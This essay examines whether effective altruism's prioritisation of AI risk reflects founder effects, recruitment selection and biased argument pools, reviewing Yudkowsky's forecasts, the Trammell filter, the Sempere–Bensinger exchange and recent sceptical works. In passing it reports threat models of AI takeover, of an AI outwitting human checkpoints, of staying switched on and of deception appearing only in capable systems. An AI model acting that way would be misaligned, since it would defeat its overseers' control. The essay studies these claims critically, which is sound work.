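Even if the founders were convinced about AI from the start, their conviction could have spread in different ways. They might have passed on their arguments, passed on their conclusions, or attracted people already inclined to agree, and most movements do some of each.

Giving someone an argument doesn't bypass their reasons. A student who learns a proof from a teacher believes the theorem because of both the teacher and the proof. Several members of the movement describe changing their minds this way. One wrote on the EA Forum in 2022 that they had come for GiveWell's charities, took several years to come around to longtermism, and never felt duped.

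Gleiberman's paper describes a "credibility bridge", in which recruits start with a banal claim such as "it's good to help others" and move by small steps to the view that they should go into banking to pay for AI researchers' personal assistants. Gleiberman calls this indoctrination. But a good mathematics course also moves by small steps from obvious premises to surprising conclusions, so the objection succeeds only if one of the steps fails.

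Gleiberman argues that words change their meaning as newcomers become committed members. To a newcomer, "evidence and reason" suggests randomised trials, whereas to a committed member it often means multiplying subjective probabilities by enormous stakes. Someone who agreed to follow the evidence in the first sense may later feel bound to follow it in the second. That would be an error, because agreeing to trust trials doesn't commit anyone to trusting guesses. "Impartiality" also expands, from people who live far away to people who will live far in the future, but this is less damaging because a speaker can state the extension openly and a listener can reject it.

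Passing on conclusions does bypass the newcomer's own assessment. Another forum user wrote in 2020 that "basically all the smart EA people I trust" seemed to be longtermists, and said they felt a vague obligation to join in. The same user also found the view well argued, so even this case is mixed. Members who defer in this way are the most exposed to any mistake the founders made.

A movement can also reach a consensus by attracting like-minded people, without changing anyone's mind. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, went to a conference to find out what the movement's core members thought. He found that most of them favoured work on the far future, and was "quite happy with that" because the reasoning seemed sound to him. But he was uneasy that the movement's publicity didn't match its core members' views, and compared this mismatch, with some exaggeration, to the structure of a conspiracy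 or a church.

The Centre for Effective Altruism pictured recruitment as a funnel, which people enter when they first hear of EA and leave by dropping out or becoming deeply involved. Around 2017 it began to put more effort into people who seemed likely to become deeply involved. Notes from a 2014 conversation between two members already record a wish for "people that are more EA". Gleiberman adds that many who had resisted the focus on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018.

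None of this weakens the reasons of someone who assessed the case for prioritizing AI risk before joining, but it does make agreement within the group much less informative. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case and 100 find it convincing. If 60 of those 100 join an EA group, and only 10 of the other 900 do, about 86% of the group will find the case convincing, even though 90% of the students who heard it did not.

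The report on the movement's 2017 survey suggested that attraction is only part of the explanation. Newcomers typically came for poverty relief and then took up other causes, and AI seemed to become more appealing "with time and further exposure". But comparing new members with old ones can mislead. If members who cared mainly about poverty were more likely to leave, the old members who remained would be more worried about AI on average, even if nobody had changed their mind. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, including those who quit.

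They would then need to find out why people had changed their minds. It would be a sign of deference if members' views shifted soon after leaders' views did, without any new argument or evidence, or if converts couldn't explain the strongest objection to their new view. Gleiberman's texts can't settle this, and neither can the converts' own accounts, because few people remember being persuaded by admiration for their friends.

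The evidence therefore best supports a fairly modest version of the historical premise. People who took existential risk seriously helped to build the movement, made sure that newcomers would hear about it, and had some influence on who stayed. That would explain why EA considered AI risk long before most other communities did. The founders' convictions may also explain why members still believe AI should be a priority, but that depends on how much of the later agreement came from deference and selection, which nobody has measured.

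### A hundred effective altruisms

In 2022 a member posted a thought experiment on the EA Forum, asking how similar the movement's priorities would be across 100 timelines in which effective altruism emerged. The member suspected that our priorities owe something to founder effects, and that a cause with a strong early advocate is probably larger now than it ideally should be. The member also noted that 69% of effective altruists live in just five rich countries and that men and women in the movement rank causes differently, and concluded that careers in EA should be spread across more causes.

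A reply accepted the exercise but concluded that in many of these timelines EA would fail to take AI risk seriously, and that this would be a big loss. Factory farming can become a priority only if enough utilitarian philosophers or animal activists are around to raise the subject, and AI risk similarly needs enough people to raise it. Once a subject has been raised, a movement that thinks well enough should be able to correct for at least some of the accidents of who founded it.

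This reply relies on the disputed claim that the movement is mistaken in timelines where it neglects AI. Someone who doubts the AI priority could just as well say that our timeline is one of the unlucky ones. The reply would be an independent argument only if it rested on something both sides accept, such as how much more capable AI has become since the movement began.

But the reply is right that variation between timelines doesn't show that our own is wrong. What matters is how the movement would behave in two different sets of timelines, one where AI deserves to be a priority and one where it doesn't. Suppose that EA would prioritise AI in 30 out of 100 timelines of the first set and in only 3 out of 100 of the second. Then most versions of the movement would miss a real danger, and yet our movement's endorsement would multiply the odds that the priority is correct by ten. Now suppose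 that EA would prioritise AI in 90 out of 100 timelines of either set. The movement would be admirably consistent, and its endorsement would be worthless. (A shared culture could easily produce this kind of consistency.)

It also matters why the movement leaves AI out in a given timeline. It may never have heard the arguments, like the student's friend in the debating society, or it may have studied and rejected them. The original thought experiment doesn't distinguish these cases.

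The claim about founder effects also applies to global poverty. GiveWell's founders and Singer, an early supporter of both GiveWell and Giving What We Can, were early and energetic advocates of global health charities. If early advocacy makes a cause larger than it should be, global health may be too large as well, so a donor can't use the argument to decide which way to move money. The argument is a reason to be less sure of any ranking of causes, which is closer to what the member recommended.

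Founders may also have more influence over when a movement takes up a cause than over whether it does. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* made the idea of dangerous machines familiar decades before EA existed, and one forum commenter argued in 2026 that recent progress in AI might have brought public warnings with or without EA. If so, in many of the alternative histories in which EA ignored AI in 2012, its members would be worried about AI by now.

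### The forecasts that failed

The second premise of the argument from origins is that the founders' convictions didn't track the truth. Nobody can yet check whether they were right about a catastrophe, but they made other predictions about technology that we can check. Yudkowsky's predictions have attracted the most attention. He didn't found any of the main EA organisations, but he and Bostrom did more than anyone to develop and spread the worry about AI.

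Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, assembled a list of misses:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
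- In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon outgrow everyone else's control.
- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps. Most of them assumed a very sudden leap in AI's abilities.

Garfinkel admits that he chose bad predictions on purpose and that a balanced survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and it seems harsh to judge a man in his forties by an essay he wrote at 20. Garfinkel replies that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles what Yudkowsky says now. In both cases he has been much more confident than others that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

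Some of this history counts in Yudkowsky's favour. Garfinkel understands fear of nanotechnology to have been a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, which was meant to protect humanity by building a superintelligence first. Yudkowsky later decided that he had badly underestimated how hard it would be to make such a machine safe, which called his own life's work into question. People who are rationalising an enthusiasm don't usually reach conclusions like that. Gleiberman suggests that transhumanists talked about safety to make their advocacy of AI respectable, but this is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's later wish for international law to ban the largest computing clusters.

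His belief that AI would be dangerous was therefore somewhat responsive to reasons. His change of mind about the danger doesn't show the same of his belief that AI would be enormously important, which he held both before and after. If an off-track influence such as science fiction was at work, it more likely shaped his belief in AI's importance, which is also the belief that has held up best.

### Scoring the debate with Hanson

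Scoring everyone's predictions in one long document is a fairer test than listing failed predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) does this for the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson and its sequels up to 2013. ("FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a rapid, local explosion in one AI's intelligence.) Five of the disagreements were relatively easy to judge by 2023.

Yudkowsky won two of his disagreements with Hanson. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project to build AI by typing in millions of facts by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. Hanson also thought computer emulations of scanned human brains were slightly more likely than AI to arrive first.

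Hanson won the other three. He expected AI designs to converge, so that systems could share what they had learned and an improvement to one would help the others. Yudkowsky expected each project to stay largely separate. On hardware, Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's, but the following decade's progress relied on vast increases in computing power. The post puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but concedes that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw.

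Hanson's wins matter because all three subjects bear on whether one project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world, which was a central premise of the early case for AI risk. But the score doesn't cover sudden takeoff itself, since in 2023 nobody could say how that dispute would end. The present case also doesn't depend on sudden takeoff in the same way, because a danger that builds up over several years across many companies would still be a danger.

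The post left some disagreements unscored because the two men had been too vague. One was whether an AI would need the knowledge that humans have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero seemed to support Yudkowsky because it mastered the board game Go without studying human games, while language models seemed to support Hanson because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. One reader commented that a prediction may have been no better than astrology if people still argue about how it turned out.

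Yudkowsky has a partial excuse for making few clear predictions. When the researcher Richard Ngo asked him which AI capabilities he had predicted between 2008 and 2015, he couldn't think of any, and said that his model of the future wasn't meant for such predictions. That may be reasonable, but it leaves little to check the model against.

### The forecasts that came true

Yudkowsky did commit to a number in one case. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records his disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does. They disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

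Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that prediction market prices had implied this was unlikely to happen that year. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano mentioned this rule but added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to update very little. One commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05 rather than 2.

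The smaller factor seems more accurate. Yudkowsky also thought AI probably wouldn't win the medal, and another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability higher than 16%. If so, Yudkowsky beat Christiano by being closer to the rest of the field, which is no sign of special insight. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) also argued that the medals revealed little about AI's progress, because the five problems that the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve.

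The more impressive success is the broad judgement that advanced AI would matter enormously, which members of this circle held when few other people did. Matthews, a former journalist who criticised EA's interest in AI in 2015 and now works for Coefficient Giving, says in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that EA was right to be open to it. Younger forecasters from the same community have also done fairly well. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the group had forecast. The forecast was too fast, but expecting AI to stall would have been much less accurate.

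A sceptic can reply that transhumanists were excited about many technologies, including nanotechnology, life extension and mind uploading, and that anyone who backs enough of them will be right about one. This reduces the credit they deserve for AI but doesn't eliminate it, because by the time EA took shape, Yudkowsky and others were devoting their careers to AI in particular. But in 1999 Yudkowsky's nearest deadline was for nanotechnology, so it would be a mistake to treat his choice of AI as the product of a tested method.

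### Good ideas and good numbers

Garfinkel's post started an argument about how to use a thinker's track record. One critic commented that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. On this view, we should defer to original thinkers mainly about which ideas to take seriously. If they tend to be overconfident, we can lower their probability estimates and still give their general outlook a lot of weight.

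Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but denied that this makes his probabilities unusually trustworthy. By 2022 the movement had already decided to take AI risk seriously, and the remaining question was how large the risk is. Garfinkel put it at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage for this century, which he regarded as extremely high, and he thought AI might well deserve more attention than any other existential risk. So although Garfinkel compiled the case against Yudkowsky's forecasts, he didn't think they discredited the cause.

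The probability that AI kills everyone matters a great deal to anyone ranking causes. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's estimate to be about 99.99%. If that estimate is right, preventing an extinction-level pandemic does lasting good in only one possible future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. At 50%, the same work loses only half its value. The first critic objected that nobody should adopt the 99.99% estimate without also adopting Yudkowsky's view that most AI safety research is useless, which makes that research look like a poor use of money too. A donor who takes the probability from Yudkowsky and the optimism about safety work from someone else may end up with a ranking that neither would accept.

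## Whether the known arguments are a biased sample

A member who distrusts both the founders' forecasts and the movement's agreement can still judge the AI priority by reading the arguments for and against it, but this works only if the arguments in circulation are a fair sample of those that people could make. Someone who has heard far more from one side can weigh every argument fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion, as a juror might after hearing the prosecution for three weeks and the defence for one afternoon.

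### Why people who study a claim tend to believe it

Supporters of an unusual claim often ask whether people who doubt it have engaged with the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length a blog post in which the economist Philip Trammell explained why the answer is less informative than it seems.

Trammell imagines people coming across claims that few others believe, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments. How convincing each person finds them depends on their actual strength, plus some random error. Those who aren't convinced enough lose interest and leave. The others explain what still bothers them, and a believer answers with a second round, after which more people leave. After a few rounds, most of those who remain are believers. But the later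 arguments have reached only people who happened to like the earlier ones. If we picked people at random and made them hear every round, Trammell says, most would be unpersuaded.

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose that 1,000 people hear the basic case for prioritizing AI risk and 100 of them go on to study it.

| | People | Persuaded, or would be if they studied the case | Share |
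|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the case | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Left early | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 170 | 17% |

Supporters can truthfully say that four out of five people who have studied the case accept it. But only the first row can be observed. If 720 of the 900 leavers would have accepted the case, the first row would be the same and the overall share would be 80%. To find out how many leavers would accept the case, somebody would have to persuade a random sample of them to come back and do the reading.

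The 17% figure doesn't show whether the case is sound either. Most people would probably reject quantum mechanics after a week's study, and they would be wrong. Noosphere89 adds that if only a few people are good at judging a subject, a small group that disagrees with everyone else may be those few people or people whom the filter has misled. It is hard to tell from outside which kind of group it is.

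Recruitment makes agreement inside a movement less informative. Trammell's filter differs because it also affects people who never join, so it weakens the claim that everyone who looks into AI risk ends up worried, even when "everyone" includes outsiders.

A long argument makes the problem worse. Suppose a case has ten steps, and nine people in ten would accept any given step. If people's doubts about different steps are independent, only 35% will accept all ten. Each of the other 65% rejects at least one step that nine people in ten accept, so a believer can correctly say of any sceptic's objection that almost everyone disagrees with it. Yet if each step has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is also only 35%.

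Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows the kind of pattern that Trammell's model predicts. The experts who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts more clearly, which makes sense if learning the concepts makes people worry. But the survey also fits the explanation that people who find the worry silly never bother to learn the concepts. Each side can also point to a gap in the other's knowledge, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

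Raemon, a reader of Noosphere89's post, thought the quality of the criticism was informative. For a while Raemon hadn't fully accepted that AI risk was a big deal, because the arguments were complicated and clever people might have made a false case look good. Reading the critics, including Hanson, helped change Raemon's mind over about four years, because they didn't seem to understand the main points.

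Poor criticism of a thesis is some evidence for it, since a badly mistaken thesis should attract at least a few good refutations. But Trammell's model also predicts poor criticism. If people who find a thesis absurd spend only an afternoon on it, their criticism is likely to be poor whether or not they are right.

A movement strengthens this filter if its first stage puts people off. A writer called 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, points out that such a movement will meet fewer objections later, because the people who would have raised them have already left. An abrasive leader also drives critics away, and can then boast that nobody has refuted the arguments. 1a3orn compares this to scam emails that are deliberately hard to believe, so that only the most gullible people reply, but thinks belief systems can come to filter people this way without anyone intending it.

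### Sempere's uneasiness about high estimates

In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, used Trammell's point to explain why he distrusted estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He wrote that a small but intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

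His essay quotes a discussion within the group that compares the result to Christian apologetics. Apologists, libertarians and Marxists all sincerely feel they win the argument, because they have published replies to every common objection and their opponents haven't read them. Full-time apologists far outnumber full-time critics of apologetics, so even a fair-minded visitor will tend to find the apologists' case better developed. The essay also mentions Aquinas's five proofs of God, which take some work to understand and more to fault.

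The comparison undermines the confidence people get from having examined the arguments and found that the better ones support their side. It doesn't show that their view is wrong, since defenders of evolution compiled similar collections of replies to creationists, and evolution is true.

The forecasters also described the skeptics who are missing from the debate. Somebody whose first reaction is that the risk can't be more than one in a million is unlikely to devote a career to saying so. Those who lose interest may include neuroscientists who think the relevant abilities are out of reach for larger neural networks, engineers who see slow progress where others see an explosion, and policy specialists who expect AI to be basically safe by default. They would probably give weak reasons if asked on the spot, and the worried side has good replies to those. If they worked on their reasons for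 years, their case might be much more competitive.

Sempere had heard people who were very worried about AI risk say that they could convince any newcomer, but only individually, because each had a different reason for disbelief. He thought we should expect this when one person improvises an objection and a whole community has prepared answers. A fairer test would gather everyone's objections and weigh them together.

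Sempere also distrusted the social setting. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI researchers and rationalists live, tended to raise their estimates of the risk. They may have met better-informed people there, but Sempere suspected that local leaders treated high estimates as the rational ones, which gave newcomers a social reason to be persuaded. He argued that separating people from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept their hosts' unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

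Sempere still put the chance of doom at about 10%. He thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably incorrect, but that the gap between his number and higher ones didn't matter much in practice. The difference made him somewhat more interested in measures that protect against many kinds of disaster, such as bunkers. A 10% risk is enormous by the standards of cause prioritization, so his essay is a better argument against near-certainty of doom than against prioritizing AI risk.

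The selection argument is a reason to give the known arguments less weight, but it doesn't establish how much less, so it doesn't produce the figure of 10%. One commenter described a similar procedure, in which someone finds the arguments persuasive, arrives at a middling probability, then lowers it to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's. The commenter also pointed out that if everyone makes such an adjustment, the most worried people have an incentive to announce more extreme numbers. Another asked why so many people settle on 5% when hardly anyone says 0.1%, and suspected that people use the number to mean "can't rule it out".

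### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger replied at length. He worked in research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Sempere remarked that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to argue the other side.

Bensinger answered that every widespread claim faces some selection. People presumably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but this doesn't stop anyone from judging whether the longer sentences are true. He thought that when both sides of a question have had advocates for decades, selection usually means that readers must spend a few more minutes searching for the best arguments. Selection by sentence length is harmless, however, because length is unrelated to which side a sentence supports. Filtering out people who find AI risk implausible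 removes mostly objections.

His point about diminishing returns is better. Even if ten times as much effort goes into finding reasons to worry, he said, this matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. A simple model supports him. Suppose that each year of one person's work has a 10% chance of finding any given argument. After ten years of work on one side and one year on the other, the two sides will have found about 65% and 10% of their arguments. After 300 years and 30 years, they will have found nearly 100% and 96%. The ratio of effort is still ten to one, but the imbalance between the known arguments has almost disappeared.

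So the absolute amount of serious sceptical work matters more than the ratio. Bensinger conceded that this work had been shallow. He thought people might have spent more effort arguing against AI risk than for it, but that the effort against it was the kind that wins a casual argument or fills a newspaper column. Someone working on the question full-time finds different arguments. The model also assumes a fixed list of arguments, but each new generation of AI systems creates new ones for both sides to find.

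Bensinger also replied that wider society pushes the other way. Machine learning researchers have financial and social reasons to say their field is safe, and they greatly outnumber the people who work on AI risk. Academics prefer to sound respectable. Around 2010, effective altruists had reason to avoid a topic that made them look like cranks. By 2023, he thought, they had an incentive to report medium-sized probabilities, high enough to please their funders but lower than MIRI's. MIRI lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, after concluding that AI was dangerous. Bensinger said the idea of AI killing everyone still sounded weird to him, and that he could judge it fairly only after thinking it over for a long time among people willing to discuss it.

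These pressures are real, but they don't cancel the bias Sempere described. Bensinger says much of the pressure on academics and engineers is to ignore the subject. That reduces the number of people who believe in the danger without producing careful arguments against it. Readers may therefore find too little worry in general opinion and too much in the detailed literature.

The two also disagreed about what would count as evidence of fairness. Bensinger pointed to a list he had published of reasons to be less worried about AI. Another commenter replied that one post weighed little against everything MIRI had written about the danger. Bensinger objected that this leaves worried people open to criticism whatever they publish. If they mostly publish reasons for worry, critics accuse them of hiding the other reasons, and if they publish both kinds equally, critics doubt that they are really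 so worried. Sempere answered that he wasn't accusing anybody of hiding anything, and that medieval scholars wrote many proofs of God's existence without any conspiracy.

He admitted that he might have made himself too hard to persuade. His remedy was to keep responding to experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments, but to give fuzzy arguments much less weight. The formula for odds supports him. The student who multiplied her odds by 3 after reading the case for AI risk was assuming that arguments this good would be three times as likely to exist if the danger was serious as if it wasn't, say 90% against 30%. But if hundreds of clever people search for years, they may find arguments this good 60% of the time even when the danger isn't serious. The factor then falls to 1.5, and the arguments alone raise her confidence from 10% to about 14%, instead of 25%.

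An experiment is harder to discount in this way, as long as the researchers would have published the opposite result too. Sempere warned that selection can also affect which evidence surfaces. Researchers who look for misbehaviour in AI models are likely to find more of it than researchers who look for something else.

### Sceptical work in 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025 the imbalance was still easy to document. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noted that newspapers and blogs covered sceptical views extensively but that hardly any scholarly publications developed them rigorously. They therefore reconstructed three popular arguments themselves:

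- Talk of extinction distracts people from the harms that AI already causes.
- The real danger is human carelessness and malice, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.
- Humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI, starting with the decision whether to build one.

They found all three unconvincing. For example, they saw little sign of distraction in California, where the governor had signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They thought checkpoints after a superintelligence arrived would come too late, because such a system could outwit us. They also thought developers at earlier checkpoints might fail to recognise the danger or to agree to stop.

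The review is fair, but it can do little to correct the imbalance. It selects arguments for their popularity in interviews and opinion pieces, and popular objections are often not the best ones. One of its authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a pause in AI development. When people who doubt a thesis don't write up their case properly, someone else has to, and readers can't tell how much better the doubters would have done.

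Ten months later, three sceptics made a stronger version of the checkpoints argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, were answering a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. The book says that engineers must make AI safe before it becomes powerful enough to kill us, because afterwards they won't get a second try. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily and far too weak to take over the world. AI systems will probably spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. The review had sorted checkpoints into those before superintelligence and those after it, and so had little to say about a long period in between. (Hanson had argued against a sudden leap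 in 2008, so a determined reader could already have found the basic idea, as Bensinger would have predicted.)

Barnett and colleagues also attack the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Evolution gave humans goals that would have been hard to predict, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to do the same. But natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so Barnett and colleagues think it more closely resembles a person's upbringing, whose results are fairly predictable. Someone raised among people who all condemn lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

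Readers on the EA Forum found gaps in the essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. One pointed out that an AI wouldn't need alien goals to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish goals might also be a disaster. Another said that some kinds of deception may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weaker ones proves little. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. They also chose the most extreme opponents available because, they say, the AI safety community has no standard text, so a member of that community who puts the risk at 10% could accept most of their essay.

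The most sustained alternative comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. The essay had such an impact that they renamed their newsletter after it and began turning it into a book for 2027 (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*). In November 2026 they started a non-profit research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani.

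STABL's founders expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of change will depend mostly on people and institutions, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks. STABL also plans regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, since many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The founders intend to repeat the tests on better models, which could produce evidence against their own views.

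Other sceptics have started to write more. The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed AI doom in a 2018 book, and in 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined but set out his objections, including that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase without limit. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right theory of intelligence, and that Pinker had repeatedly underestimated how much the next models would improve. Quillette, which published both of Pinker's pieces, lists the letter as an eight-minute read and his next contribution, *Will We All Go Together When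 We Go?* (Pinker 2026), as a 52-minute one. This is roughly what the Samotsvety forecasters wanted to see, a doubter who stays and engages with the arguments, though it took a public challenge.

### Whether the imbalance remains

The side worried about AI risk clearly has more money and people. It has large funders and a field of paid researchers, while the other side has one new research organisation, the founders of a company, and some individual writers.

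Sceptics have wealthy allies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets and linked much of the recent criticism of AI safety to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Johnston, an AI safety advocate, concedes that the groups warning about AI are also well funded. But common messages in that campaign were that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", neither of which is evidence about how dangerous AI is. Shorter sceptical pieces have also multiplied, such as Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. They make scepticism more visible, but articles of that length can't replace a research programme.

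Much of the spending on AI safety pays for technical work rather than arguments for worry, and an experiment can turn out to be reassuring. So the gap in funding overstates the gap in arguments.

If Bensinger is right about diminishing returns, the question is whether sceptics have now done enough to get their main objections on paper. They probably have for the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. A reader can find detailed criticisms of the comparison with evolution, the idea that we get only one try, and the assumption that greater intelligence brings unlimited power. A shortage of published criticism can't explain the view of someone who has read these, whether they still put the risk at 80% or find the criticisms decisive.

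The AI priority is a different claim, and the sceptical literature on it is thinner. None of these works is mainly about whether an extra dollar for AI safety does more good than one for malaria nets or farmed animals if the risk is, say, 5%. STABL's emphasis on resilience comes closest, but it concerns how to divide effort among defences against AI, not between AI and other causes. People who think AI is a middling cause have little reason to spend years proving it, so Trammell's filter probably still applies in full here.

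A large funder could find out how much this matters by picking doubters at random and paying them to spend a year studying the case and writing the best reply they can. It would publish the results regardless of the outcome. If most of the doubters ended up worried, the 80% agreement among people who have studied the case would deserve more trust. The student would have good reason to lower her factor of 3 if most of them instead produced a better version of their original objection.

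## Whether the conclusion rests on judgments that argument cannot settle

Two people could read everything both sides have written about AI risk, agree about what each argument shows, and still disagree about how high a priority AI should be because they weigh the arguments differently. This weighing is a judgment call, meaning that the available arguments and evidence do not settle it. Kahane thinks a belief's origin matters most to its justification in such cases. When a belief rests on a sense that one consideration outweighs another, rather than on a proof we can check, there may be little to examine except where that sense came from.

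Kahane adds that the intuitions on both sides may come from influences that don't track the truth. If such an influence explains only part of a belief, we should reduce our confidence in proportion. So it matters how much of the case for prioritizing AI risk depends on judgment calls, and what has shaped those judgments.

### Buhler's two arguments

Jim Buhler, who writes about longtermism on the EA Forum, published two short posts on this in March 2025. In the first, Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, argued:

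1. Beliefs about which actions improve the long-term future depend decisively on judgment calls.
2. Evolution has never selected, even indirectly, against people who get these judgment calls wrong.
3. So nobody is warranted in holding such beliefs, and we should be agnostic about what longtermism recommends.

In support of the first premise, *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* lists fifteen things that bear on whether reducing existential risk is good in the long run. They include whether humanity will stop farming animals in miserable conditions, whether digital minds can suffer, and whether another civilisation would replace us if we died out, and the last is how to weigh all the others. Pettigrew (2022) raises a similar doubt in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, pointing out that any effort to secure a long happy future also raises the chance of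 a long miserable one.

Buhler considers two ways to avoid the weighing. The first is to keep humanity alive and let our descendants, who will know more, decide whether its survival is good. But this assumes that they will get the answer right, and that what we gain if survival is good exceeds what we lose if it is bad. The second is to treat the effects we can't estimate as cancelling out, as we do with the chance that moving a hand will cause a hurricane. But here we have specific reasons on both sides. If another civilisation replaced ours, it might be wiser than us, or it might have spread through space because it didn't care how much suffering it caused. We don't know how to weigh these reasons, which is different from knowing that they balance.

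One commenter compared longtermist beliefs to forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. Well-informed people disagreed about the result, partly because of intuitions they couldn't explain, but the commenter saw no reason for them all to put the odds at 50%. Buhler replied that we have evidence that some people forecast elections well, and that a feel for social and political trends probably helped our ancestors survive. He said we have no such evidence about the far future, so he trusts a longtermist's best guess no more than a dart-throwing chimpanzee's.

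This reply suggests asking whether experience could have corrected a given judgment call. Someone who has spent years watching safety techniques fail on real models has had some feedback on guesses about next year's techniques, but nobody has had any on whether a civilisation spread across the galaxy would contain more happiness than suffering. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe fall between these two cases.

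In the second post, *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler (2025) narrowed his target to "optimistic longtermism", the view that we can help the long-term future by reducing existential risk. He asked whether the judgment calls behind this view come from a source that makes them reliable or from an evolutionary pressure towards having children. If they come from that pressure, optimistic longtermists would favour humanity's survival whether or not it was good in the long run.

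Buhler denies that this is a genetic fallacy. The arguments about the long-run value of survival have all been inconclusive, so people rely on judgment to choose a side. He thinks it is therefore more useful to ask whether this judgment is reliable than to go over the arguments again.

The second post makes the better case. The first argues that longtermists should give up their beliefs because they can't show that their judgment is reliable, and Vavova rejects arguments of this kind because they lead to general scepticism. The second points to a particular cause of error, but it needs evidence that this cause has influenced anyone.

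### Whether evolution made us optimistic

Cody Fenwick, replying to the second post, thought this evidence was missing. Anyone can tell a story in which evolution favours a belief. To show that evolution did favour it, Buhler would at least need to show that the belief is heritable, and Fenwick thought a debunker should have findings from evolutionary psychology that make selection the best explanation. The belief that we owe more to our relatives is a better candidate for such an explanation, because researchers have studied kinship in many species.

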